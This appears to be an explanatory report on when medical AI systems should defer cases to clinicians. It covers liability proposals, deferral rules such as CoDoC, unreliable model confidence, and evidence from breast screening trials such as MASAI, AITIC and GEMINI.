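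Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* suggests that manufacturers should voluntarily accept more responsibility. It argues that many manufacturers use the clinician as "a crutch" to move risk out of their products, and leave it unclear whether the clinician may rely on the output or must evaluate the case independently. It recommends that manufacturers with enough evidence claim that clinicians can rely on the tool directly. Hardian advises companies on regulation and would benefit if more of them made such claims. But a clear claim would help a hospital decide how much review a tool needs, and would make it harder for the manufacturer to blame a doctor who relied on the tool as instructed.

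US legislators have proposed increasing liability both for doctors and for the organisations that develop or deploy AI. State lawmakers introduced about 20 bills on AI liability in the first half of 2026, and Manatt Health found that none had passed. One would extend malpractice law to cover negligent or excessive reliance on AI. Another would stop developers and deployers from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the AI. In Congress, a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would make developers liable for negligence. They would also share liability for reasonably foreseeable harm with the organisations that use their tools.

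The bill on overrides most directly addresses the problem that Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe. Under it, the endocrinologist could still be liable for ignoring a good reason to order a biopsy, but the developer of a tool that wrongly cleared a cancer couldn't use his signature alone as a defense.

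## Choosing which cases go to a clinician

Where no law requires a clinician's signature, a hospital can let an AI decide some cases and send the rest to clinicians. A clinician's review prevents an error only when the AI is wrong about the case and the clinician is right, so an hour of review may prevent several errors or none, depending on which cases the hospital sends.

### The deferral rule

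The basic rule is to defer a case when the expected harm of the AI's decision exceeds the expected harm of the clinician's decision plus the cost of the clinician's time. Expected harm is the chance of an error multiplied by the damage the error would do. If A is the expected harm when the AI decides, C the expected harm when the clinician decides, and t the cost of the clinician's time, the hospital should defer when:

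A > C + t

The clinician's accuracy matters as much as the AI's. If an AI and radiologists each misread 40% of badly blurred scans, sending these scans to a radiologist takes time without reducing the expected harm. The patients would be better off with a new scan.

The size of the harm matters too. Suppose an AI makes mistakes in 0.5% of blood thinner renewals and 5% of skin cream renewals, and a doctor's review would halve both rates. If a mistake with the blood thinner does 50 times as much harm as one with the cream, reviewing a blood thinner renewal prevents five times as much harm on average as reviewing a cream renewal, even though the AI makes mistakes with the cream ten times as often.

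When a clinician reviews a case, she gives up the good she could do elsewhere, which is small in a quiet clinic and large where patients are already queuing. A hospital with a fixed number of reviews doesn't need to quantify this loss. It can rank cases by A − C, the harm that a review would prevent, and defer the highest-ranked cases first until clinicians run out of time or review stops helping. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that assigning cases by this gap makes the best use of a fixed capacity, provided the hospital knows how accurate the AI and the clinicians are on each kind of case.

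### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases in three groups, and all errors are equally harmful.

| Group | Cases | AI error rate | Clinician error rate | Errors prevented per 100 cases deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 0.5% | 1% | −0.5 |
| Harder | 200 | 6% | 3% | 3 |
| Hardest | 100 | 15% | 10% | 5 |

The AI alone would make 3.5 errors in the easy group, 12 in the harder group and 15 in the hardest, or 30.5 in total. Clinicians alone would make 7, 6 and 10, or 23 in total. If clinicians have time for only 200 cases, the hospital should send them all 100 cases from the hardest group and 100 from the harder group.

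| Arrangement | Cases clinicians decide | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 30.5 |
| 200 cases chosen at random | 200 | 29 |
| Best-chosen 200 | 200 | 22.5 |
| Best-chosen 300 | 300 | 19.5 |
| Clinicians alone | 1,000 | 23 |

Deferring the best-chosen 200 cases to clinicians leads to slightly fewer errors than having clinicians decide every case, and it takes a fifth of the work. Deferring 300 gives the fewest possible errors. Beyond that, each extra deferral adds errors, because the AI is more accurate than the clinicians on the easy cases.

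In the same example, when the hospital has room for 200 reviews, one more review would prevent 0.03 errors, a value Wu and colleagues call the "shadow price" of capacity. If each review takes three minutes, preventing one error takes an hour of clinician time in the hardest group and 100 minutes in the harder group. A hospital whose doctors could prevent more harm in the same time by seeing other patients should defer only the hardest cases, or none.

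Ranking cases by the AI's error rate alone can waste reviews. Suppose clinicians are wrong about 14% of the hardest cases instead of 10%, so that deferring all 100 prevents only one error. With its 200 reviews, a hospital will then prevent 4 errors if it sends the hardest cases first, but 6 if it sends the 200 harder cases instead.

These figures depend on several assumptions. The hospital knows every error rate and can tell which group a case belongs to before anyone decides it. Clinicians decide the deferred cases without the AI's advice and are as accurate on them as on an ordinary mix of cases. Waiting for a review does not harm patients, which may not be true where reviewers have a queue.

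Ranking also requires the hospital to have all the cases at once. When cases arrive one at a time, it needs a deferral threshold instead, such as the value of A − C that a fifth of its past cases exceeded. On a busy day, it will have to raise the threshold or let patients wait. Wu and colleagues tried a compromise on banking records, using software that held tasks and assigned them in batches of 100. This modestly reduced errors but delayed the decisions. A hospital could do the same with routine screening images, but not with emergencies.

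### How CoDoC learned when to defer

An early demonstration of the rule was CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Google DeepMind and Google Research published in 2023. CoDoC is an addition to an existing AI that reads medical images and gives each one a score from 0 (certain that there is no disease) to 1 (certain that there is). Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, describe how it works:

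1. The hospital collects past cases, typically a few hundred. For each one it needs the AI's score, the clinician's reading and the true answer, for example from a biopsy. CoDoC doesn't need the images.
2. CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each level of the AI's score. The comparison gives what the researchers call an "advantage function".
3. CoDoC finds the range of scores in which the clinicians were more accurate. This is usually in the middle.
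4. When a new patient's score falls in that range, CoDoC defers to a clinician. When the score is very low or very high, it accepts the AI's decision.

Suppose the AI was right on 70% of past mammograms with scores near 0.5, and radiologists were right on 85%. CoDoC would defer a new mammogram with that score to a radiologist. If the AI was right on 99.8% of past mammograms with scores near 0.02, and radiologists on 99.5%, CoDoC would leave a new one to the AI. Because CoDoC compares the AI's accuracy with the radiologists', it comes closer to the deferral rule than a system that defers whenever the AI is unsure.

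The researchers tested CoDoC on UK breast screening records and compared it with having two radiologists read each case, with a third opinion when they disagreed. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it cut false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI products, again without missing more disease.

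*Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) reports further results from the same research. In a US mammography dataset, where a single radiologist reads each image, the system produced 32% fewer false positives with 55% less work. The underlying AI became much less accurate in a new population, but after training on only 40 cases from that population, the combined system again did better than either the AI or the clinicians alone.

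These results all come from historical records, and no clinic used CoDoC to make decisions about patients. When the system deferred an image, the researchers used the clinician's original decision, which assumes that clinicians would give the same answer if an AI had referred the image to them. Dvijotham and Cemgil acknowledge that hospitals and manufacturers will have to learn how clinicians behave when working with such a system. Prospective trials of AI in breast screening provide stronger evidence about the effect on patients.

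Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues tested a simpler rule that uses the AI's uncertainty without comparing it with the radiologists' accuracy. Their AI gives each mammogram a probability of cancer and an estimate of how uncertain that probability is, according to Healthcare in Europe. The best measure of uncertainty was entropy, which is highest when the AI puts the chance of cancer in the most suspicious region at about 50%. If the AI is confident, it clears the woman or recalls her without a radiologist. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram.

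AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that the rule was tested on 41,469 past mammograms from 15,522 Dutch women. Screening with the rule found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 screened, similar to double reading. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* reports that it also cut radiologists' workload by 38%. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Verboom said "We're not there yet" about sending women home without a radiologist seeing their mammograms.

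### Learning to defer with real radiologists

In "learning to defer", researchers train a deferral rule on past decisions. They have mostly tested it with simulated clinicians, because few datasets record what real clinicians decided. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read, with and without an AI's suggestions. They combined the radiologists' answers into one reading for each of 14 conditions.

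Their rule accepts the AI's answer, sends the X-ray to a radiologist, or sends it to a radiologist along with the AI's suggestion. It reached 97.5% accuracy while deferring 38% of decisions. The AI alone, the radiologists alone and the radiologists with the AI's suggestions each scored about 92%. A conventional rule that could choose only between the AI and an unaided radiologist scored 92.0%, no better than the AI alone.

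The result supports showing a clinician the AI's answer only where it tends to help. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in two larger sets of X-rays, but for those they had to simulate both the AI and the AI-assisted radiologists. The gain on the real readings is large for a dataset of only 324 images, and they suspect the conventional rule did badly because there was too little data to train it. Combining the radiologists also hid the differences between them, and a hospital with one radiologist on duty can't combine several.

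The rule performed just as well when it was given only the condition the radiologist was looking for, without the AI's score or the image. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a list showing, for each condition, whether its AI, its radiologists or the two together are most accurate.

### Limited capacity, fatigue and changing reviewers

A hospital may not have enough past decisions to build such a list. Wu and colleagues designed software that estimates each reader's accuracy on similar cases while it assigns work, and updates the estimate after each outcome. It also keeps a tally for each reader, which rises when the reader gets more than their planned share of the work. Before choosing a reader, it subtracts a penalty based on this tally from the reader's estimated accuracy, so an overloaded clinician receives a case only if she is much better at it than the alternative.

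In a test on pathology images, software divided the cases equally between two readers, and the error rate was about 23%. A rule that had seen all the outcomes in advance achieved 16%, so having to learn during the work added about seven percentage points. The software still led to fewer errors than random assignment at every division of the work the researchers tried. But both readers were AI systems rather than clinicians, and the software learned the right answer after each case, whereas in cancer screening a hospital may not find out for years that it missed a tumour.

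Clinicians' accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in a workshop. Their specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. A rule based on a radiologist's average accuracy would send her too few cases when she is fresh and too many when she is tired.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a method that considers how many cases a reviewer has already handled when deciding whether to send her another. It may send her a difficult image at the start of a shift and leave a similar one to the AI at the end. During training, the software is rewarded for each correct decision and penalised if the reviewer's share of the cases falls outside a set range. On four collections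 of images, two of them medical or biological, FALCON was more accurate than methods that assume the reviewer's performance stays constant, whatever share of cases the AI handled.

Zhang and colleagues simulated the fatigue, however. Their simulated reviewers improved briefly and then got worse, made mistakes at random regardless of how hard an image was, and didn't recover until the next session. A real doctor can take a break or pass the case to a rested colleague. Either may be safer than leaving the hardest cases of the afternoon to an AI that is bad at them.

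Mou and colleagues use a reviewer's recent record instead of a count of cases. Their software tracks whether the reviewer was right about the cases it recently sent and combines this with the pattern it learned in training. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired during each day and recovered less as the week went on. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition gets a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The software achieved about 0.837, compared with 0.792 for a rule that ignored time. The researchers had exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to tell apart, so a hospital should expect a smaller improvement.

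The software can measure a reviewer's performance only on the cases it sends her. If it stops sending cases to a tired doctor, it can't detect when she has recovered, so it needs to keep sending her a few. Mou and colleagues also warn that an employer could use these records of reviewers' performance to monitor individual staff, and recommend using them only for deferral decisions.

### Errors the AI makes confidently

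None of these methods reliably catches an AI error in a case that looks safe. If an AI gives a score of 0.01 to the mammogram of a woman with cancer, CoDoC will accept it along with the scores of thousands of healthy women. In the worked example, the 700 easy cases contain 3.5 AI errors that no clinician sees. Having clinicians decide those cases instead wouldn't help overall, since they would make 7 errors.

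If missed disease does much more harm than false alarms, a hospital can have clinicians check the cases the AI clears. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated this for liver cancer. Radiologists examined the images in which one AI found no lesion and those that a second AI judged not to need a recall. Sensitivity was no worse than under the original arrangement, specificity was better, and the workload fell by 54.5%. A programme in which nearly every image is normal would probably save much less work, because the AI would clear most images and clinicians would still have to check them. Clinicians could instead check a sample of the cleared images, which would at least show how often the AI is confidently wrong.

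An AI's confidence can help choose which cases to defer to a clinician only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Good calibration does not guarantee this. An AI is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. An AI that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every case is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which cases to defer.

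In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight models that can read images and answer questions in words. They showed the models 1,206 brain scan slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 from healthy volunteers. Each model answered whether a slice showed a tumour or other gross abnormality and gave its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers then looked for a confidence threshold above which a hospital could accept the answers.

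For the glioma patients, no threshold kept any model's error rate among accepted answers to 5%, even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. At a 10% error rate, the best model could handle 24.4% of the slices and the others at most 2.5%. MedGemma-4B, a model adapted for medicine, had an average confidence of 95% but missed more than half of the abnormal slices. The confidence of the best model, Gemma-4-12B, was about 97% both when it correctly reported an abnormality and when it reported one that wasn't there.

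Recalibration can't solve this problem. Lowering every confidence figure so that the average matched the model's accuracy would leave the cases in the same order, so a threshold would still accept the same ones. For two of the models, accepting every "tumour" answer regardless of confidence let the AI handle more slices at a 20% error rate than any confidence threshold did.

The models were fairly small and freely available, and they saw single slices without the rest of the scan or the patient's history. The labels also counted changes caused by treatment as abnormal. Stronger models may produce more useful confidence figures, but a hospital would need to test this on its own cases before using those figures to decide which cases its doctors see.

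### Scores that fail in a new population

A score that works in one hospital may fail in another that has different scanners or patients. In the brain scan experiment, the relationship between confidence and accuracy reversed between glioma patients and healthy volunteers for all eight models, though only weakly for some. Gemma-4-12B was more confident when it reported an abnormality than when it didn't. Among glioma patients, its reports of an abnormality were also right more often than its all-clear answers. Among healthy volunteers, every report of an abnormality was wrong, so the model was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

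Testing on the wrong population can make a dangerous model look safe. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rarely reported an abnormality, so it correctly classified 84% of the scan slices from healthy volunteers, but it detected only 4% of the abnormal slices from glioma patients.

The calibration method that works best at one site may not work best at another. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven calibration methods on familiar images and again on images from other sources, using eight underlying models. For most of the models that read eye photographs, the two rankings had little or no relation, or the order tended to reverse.

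Good average calibration can also hide poor calibration on rare diseases. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites work by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues which found that deferral can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when the AI looks well calibrated overall. Suppose an AI is slightly too cautious about a common rash and far too confident about a rare skin cancer. The rashes dominate the average, so the AI looks well calibrated even though it refers the rashes to doctors and handles the cancers itself.

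*Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) proposes a system that gives a single diagnosis when the evidence is strong and a list of possible diagnoses when the evidence is less clear. The lists come from conformal prediction, which uses past cases with known answers to make them long enough to include the right diagnosis at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. The system defers when the image looks too different from those used to set it up.

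That guarantee applies only to patients who resemble the past cases. The check for unfamiliar images is meant to catch patients who don't, but it can also flag a difficult case of a familiar kind as unfamiliar. *OmniMed-Jev* also cites evidence that the guarantees are weaker than they appear when clinical conditions change.

The safest course is to test the deferral rule on local patients and report the results separately for each important condition. CoDoC's success with 40 new cases suggests that adapting a rule needn't take much data. But 40 consecutive screening mammograms would usually include no cancer, so a hospital would have to select cases with known outcomes to learn anything about missed cancers.

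### How reviewers respond to deferred cases

A rule that picks the right cases can still fall short if clinicians handle those cases differently. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 US clinicians who care for hospital patients. They read cases of acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of these three possible causes.

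Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions, including wrong ones. For the other group, the researchers used the known diagnoses to replace the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The table shows how the clinicians did on the conditions where the researchers had marked a prediction as potentially harmful.

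| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the AI's wrong predictions stopped them from prompting unneeded treatment. But clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI, and the increase was statistically significant. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, though this could be due to chance.

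When the AI showed no prediction for pneumonia, the clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had all confirmed that it didn't mean that. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to other causes. Practice might help, since clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed only slightly more treatments than they did unaided. However, these clinicians also differed from the others in age and profession.

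This tests the assumption behind CoDoC's results directly but imperfectly. The AI withheld its output on one condition while giving it on others, whereas CoDoC hands the whole decision to the clinician. The clinicians also worked from an online survey. Still, the effect could be large enough to change which arrangement is best. If clinicians made a third more errors on the 300 deferred cases in the worked example, total errors would rise from 19.5 to about 24.8, which is fewer than the AI would make alone but more than clinicians would make if they decided every case.

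The mix of deferred cases may also affect reviewers. An AI trained on few examples of a condition tends to make less certain predictions about it, and so defers those cases more often. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, of which only 3.2% showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. This may benefit those patients, but if the condition is equally common among new patients, about one in seven X-rays deferred to a reviewer will show it, compared with one in 31 overall.

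Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people without special training to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the galaxies were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. They did worse on whichever type was more common. The researchers think participants expected a more even mix and wrongly switched answers after a long run of identical ones.

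Radiologists looking for disease may react differently from members of the public looking at galaxies. Research on airport security and cancer screening has found the opposite problem, in which people overlook things they rarely see. Both findings are reasons to measure reviewers' accuracy on the cases they will receive. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the deferred cases may be an uneven mix. A hospital could also add some routine cases, though reviewing them would take time.

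### Getting a language model to defer

A language model that drafts a reply to a patient has no score like the one CoDoC uses. A developer can ask the model how confident it is, but the brain scan experiment shows that its answer may be unreliable. Developers with access to the model's internal calculations can use the probabilities it assigns to its words, or train a separate model to predict its mistakes. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues cite a comparison of nine such measures on medical images. The measures differed most among high-confidence answers, which are the ones a hospital would accept without review.

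Another approach is to instruct the model to defer when it is unsure, but models don't do this consistently. *CLEAR* (2026) gave models several ways to avoid answering a medical question. They most often rejected all the answers on offer, less often said they didn't know, and least often asked for help, which is the response a deferral system needs. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), the model Qwen3-14B declined to answer 22.2% of questions with instructions alone, but 1.3% when the prompt also included a few worked examples. Its accuracy also rose, so it may have had less reason to decline. Even so, a hospital that edits its prompt could unexpectedly send its doctors many times more cases to review, or almost none.

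Sometimes the model lacks a fact that it could get without a doctor. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models 50 fictitious patients, each presented with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available information. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information, or defer to a clinician. They did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Even when the models had all the information, Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen asked for more information in half.

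Letting Qwen request an extra fact didn't clearly make it more accurate. It made a diagnosis more often when it selected the fact itself than when it received one at random, but it wasn't reliably more likely to be right. Adding this option to a choice between answering and abstaining prevented some wrong diagnoses but also lost some correct ones.

Distinguishing cases that lack a fact from cases that need judgment is still useful when the fact is easy to find. If the software drafting the ibuprofen reply doesn't have the patient's medication list, it should retrieve the list before taking up a physician's time. If the list shows a blood thinner, a fixed rule can send the draft to a clinician however confident the model is. Similar rules could cover chest pain, pregnancy or any change of dose.

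Such a rule doesn't depend on the language model to recognise the danger. It can fail if the record is out of date or if nobody anticipated a risk, and a long list of rules may send doctors many harmless cases. The hospital can improve the rule by measuring how often the model is wrong for each type of request and how much a clinician's review reduces those errors.

Counting how often a model defers doesn't show whether it defers the right cases. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that physicians get no warning of a wrong answer when the model doesn't abstain, but that a higher abstention rate alone doesn't show that a model is safe. The researchers recommend checking whether errors are more common among the abstentions and whether physician review of those cases helps.

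Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past drafts with known answers, 50 of them wrong, and its rule defers 200. Choosing 200 at random would include about 10 of the wrong drafts. If the rule selects 35 of them, the error rate is 17.5% among the deferred drafts and about 1.9% among the rest. The hospital can then ask its clinicians to review the 200 and count how many of the 35 errors they correct. It can also decide whether patients can safely receive the other 800 without review.

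## Judging trials in which AI replaces readings of screening images

Breast screening offers some of the best evidence on whether patients can safely go without a clinician's review. Most European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so researchers can measure what happens when AI replaces some of those readings. News reports on these trials usually lead with the share of readings saved, which doesn't show whether a radiologist still saw every image.

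### Three changes to double reading

When two radiologists disagree about a woman's mammograms, readers settle the case in a further step called arbitration or consensus. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want to recall her.

AI can replace one of the two readers, so that a radiologist and the AI each read every image and people arbitrate their disagreements. It can sort images by risk, sending low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. Or it can clear the low-risk images itself, without a radiologist seeing them. The table uses invented shares for 1,000 women.

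| Arrangement | Radiologists' readings | Women whose images no radiologist reads |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 2,000 | 0 |
| AI replaces one reader | 1,000 | 0 |
| One reader for 90% of women, two for 10% | 1,100 | 0 |
| AI clears 45% of women, two readers for the rest | 1,100 | 450 |

The last two arrangements both cut readings by 45%, but only one of them sends women home without a radiologist seeing their images.

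### MASAI: one radiologist for most women

The Swedish MASAI trial tested sorting by risk. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. A commercial AI called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, set out how the score determined the reading:

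| AI score | Radiologists | AI's marks on the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | Hidden |
| 8 or 9 | One | Shown |
| 10 | Two | Shown |

Radiologists also recalled women in the top 1% of risk unless they saw an obvious false positive. If a tenth of women score 10, this arrangement needs 1,100 readings per 1,000 women instead of 2,000. According to Sánchez, the number of readings actually fell by 44.2%.

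| Result | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers found after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of the last one. They are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20% to 30% of them on the earlier mammogram.

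The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could explain the difference. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as an established reduction, which goes further than the data allow. The trial was designed to test non-inferiority, meaning here that AI-supported screening would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard.

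The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it came mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. The trial counted interval cancers as those missed by screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers instead of 82, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Some of the 76 extra cancers would probably have caused symptoms after the two-year follow-up, and finding those early may help the patient. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have done harm, in which case treating them is a harm of screening. Sánchez points out that MASAI measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

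The characteristics of the interval cancers are more encouraging. The AI group had 43 of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59 in the control group, and 38 large tumours, compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

MASAI also changed two things at once. The AI decided how many radiologists would read each examination, and it marked suspicious areas for them on the higher-risk ones. The trial can't separate the effects of these changes, so a programme that used AI only to drop second readings might not find as many extra cancers.

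A radiologist still read every image, so the trial did not test autonomous operation. Jessie Gommers, the first author, said in ecancer's report that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The trial is strong evidence for dropping the second reading of most mammograms, at least with moderately to highly experienced radiologists and the one AI product and one type of mammography machine tested.

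### AITIC: no radiologist for low-risk women

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested counting some images as normal without a radiologist reading them. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, covers 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. The researchers assessed every woman's images in two ways in parallel. In one, two radiologists read the images independently. In the other, images that the AI system Transpara classed as low risk counted as normal unread, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

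| Per 1,000 women | Double reading | AI arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' readings | 2,000 | 728 |
| Cancers found | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 48 | 55 |

Readings fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose by 15.2%. Recalls rose by 14.8% and did not meet the trial's non-inferiority criterion. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the recall rates but wrongly reports that they met it.

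The extra recalls were about as productive as ordinary ones, since both arrangements recalled between seven and eight women for each cancer found. But they do take up time. Hovda and colleagues allowed a minute per reading and an hour per recalled woman. At those rates, the AI arrangement saves about 21 hours of reading per 1,000 women but adds 7 hours of assessments, which offsets a third of the saving.

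Both increases came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, where the AI arrangement found 1.6 more cancers and recalled 13 more women per 1,000. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, detection and recalls stayed about the same while readings fell by 65.5%. A programme that uses tomosynthesis might therefore save time without more recalls, but it would probably not find more cancers.

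### What a paired design can show

Two radiologists also read the images that the AI cleared in AITIC, so the trial could detect some of the AI's misses without leaving those women undiagnosed. The paired design also removes chance differences between two groups of women, so it needs fewer participants than a randomised trial.

*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, the maker of Transpara, reports that the AI arrangement missed 11 cancers and double reading missed 54. In 10 of the 11 cases, only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer, which suggests that these cancers were hard to see. The company's counts imply that the AI arrangement found 43 more cancers than double reading, but the published detection rates imply about 30 more. The two counts may therefore cover different kinds of miss.

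With this design, a cancer that both arrangements missed goes undetected until the woman develops symptoms or comes back for her next screening. The design also can't compare interval cancers as MASAI did, because there was only one group of women and each had the benefit of both arrangements. It also can't show what would happen in a programme where no radiologist looks at the cleared images, for instance if a new scanner shifted the AI's scores and nobody noticed.

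Removing readers doesn't by itself find more cancers. Sossavi and colleagues include a Swedish simulation on 14,772 past tomosynthesis examinations, in which AI cleared about half of the images and two radiologists read the rest. This found 121 cancers, compared with 127 for double reading. In AITIC, the radiologists had the AI's help with the images they still read, which probably explains why that arrangement found more cancers than double reading. A hospital that used AI only to clear images would probably miss a few cancers that double reading would find.

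ScreenPoint states that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use. A hospital that adopted the AITIC arrangement would therefore be using the product outside its approved purpose, even before the EU's new oversight duties apply. According to Allegretto, the researchers called for more work on the legal and safety questions.

### When AI replaces the second reader

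Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI automatically halves the number of initial readings radiologists do. It may also lead to more arbitration, because an AI and a radiologist can disagree more often than two radiologists do.

Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies, most of them simulations on past records, covering about a million screening examinations. On average, cancer detection and recalls were the same with AI as without it. Most arrangements that sorted images by risk cut first readings by 44% to 70% without adding arbitration. But when AI replaced a reader, arbitration roughly quadrupled in two of the largest simulations.

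In one of these, from Australia, the share of women whose images went to arbitration rose by 15 percentage points, or 150 extra arbitrations per 1,000 women. If each arbitration takes as much staff time as five ordinary readings, the extra ones use up 750 of the 1,000 readings saved. With a stricter AI threshold, the share rose by only 5 points, which would use up 250.

Replacing one of two radiologists with AI doesn't always increase arbitration. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, images from 55,581 women were read both by two radiologists and by a radiologist and an AI. The radiologist and AI sent 21% fewer cases to arbitration and found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists.

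In simulations, researchers usually have to guess how arbitrators would have decided. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) instead asked 22 readers to arbitrate 8,732 cases from two London screening centres, following each centre's rules. The AI came from Google, whose staff took part in the research. After arbitration, a radiologist with the AI was non-inferior to two radiologists in both sensitivity and specificity.

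| | Arbitrates disagreements only | Arbitrates every proposed recall |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrations with two radiologists | 891 | 2,558 |
| Arbitrations with a radiologist and AI | 2,158 | 3,125 |
| Increase | 142% | 22% |
| Reported saving in reading time | 36% | 44% |

The savings are calculated as if an arbitration took five times as long as a reading. The starting total also appears to omit the arbitration that the centres already did. With that included, the published counts give savings of about 33% and 34%, which are still large but smaller than the 50% that the first readings alone would suggest.

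Arbitrators also discarded some of the AI's most useful findings. Before arbitration, the radiologist or the AI had flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screening rounds, compared with 15% for two radiologists. After arbitration, these figures fell to 9% and 6%. In all, arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer at the time or were diagnosed later.

The arbitrators often had a reason, since in 36 of the 84 women whose cancer location the researchers knew, the AI had flagged the woman without marking the cancer correctly. They also spared about 3,900 women without cancer a needless recall. Showing arbitrators more clearly why the AI was suspicious might help them catch more of the early cancers, but the study didn't test this.

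### GEMINI: AI as a partial and an extra reader

A programme can limit the extra arbitration by accepting the AI as second reader only when it agrees with the first reader not to recall a woman. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) modelled this in the GEMINI study of 10,889 women in Aberdeen, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

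All the women had ordinary double reading while an AI called Mia ran in the background. In a live part of the study, readers re-examined the images of 1,345 women whom the AI had flagged for recall but the radiologists had cleared. They recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that double reading had found. Nearly two thirds of the extra reviews took 30 seconds or less.

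The reduction in readings was simulated. In the main arrangement, the AI replaced the second reader where it agreed that no recall was needed, and readers still carried out the extra reviews. This would have raised detection by 10.4% and left recalls about the same. It would have cut readings by 31% if one person arbitrated each case, 25% if two did and 19% if three did.

The 31% saving also leaves out women whose images the AI wasn't designed to read, about 10% of those sent to it. Two radiologists would still need to read their images, which lowers the saving to about 28% across all the women.

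De Vries and colleagues modelled 17 arrangements. One saved 44% of readings but missed a cancer that double reading had found. Another saved 37%, missed no such cancers and reduced recalls by 12.2%, but it didn't include the extra reviews that found the 11 additional cancers. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably choose a different arrangement from one worried about missed cancers.

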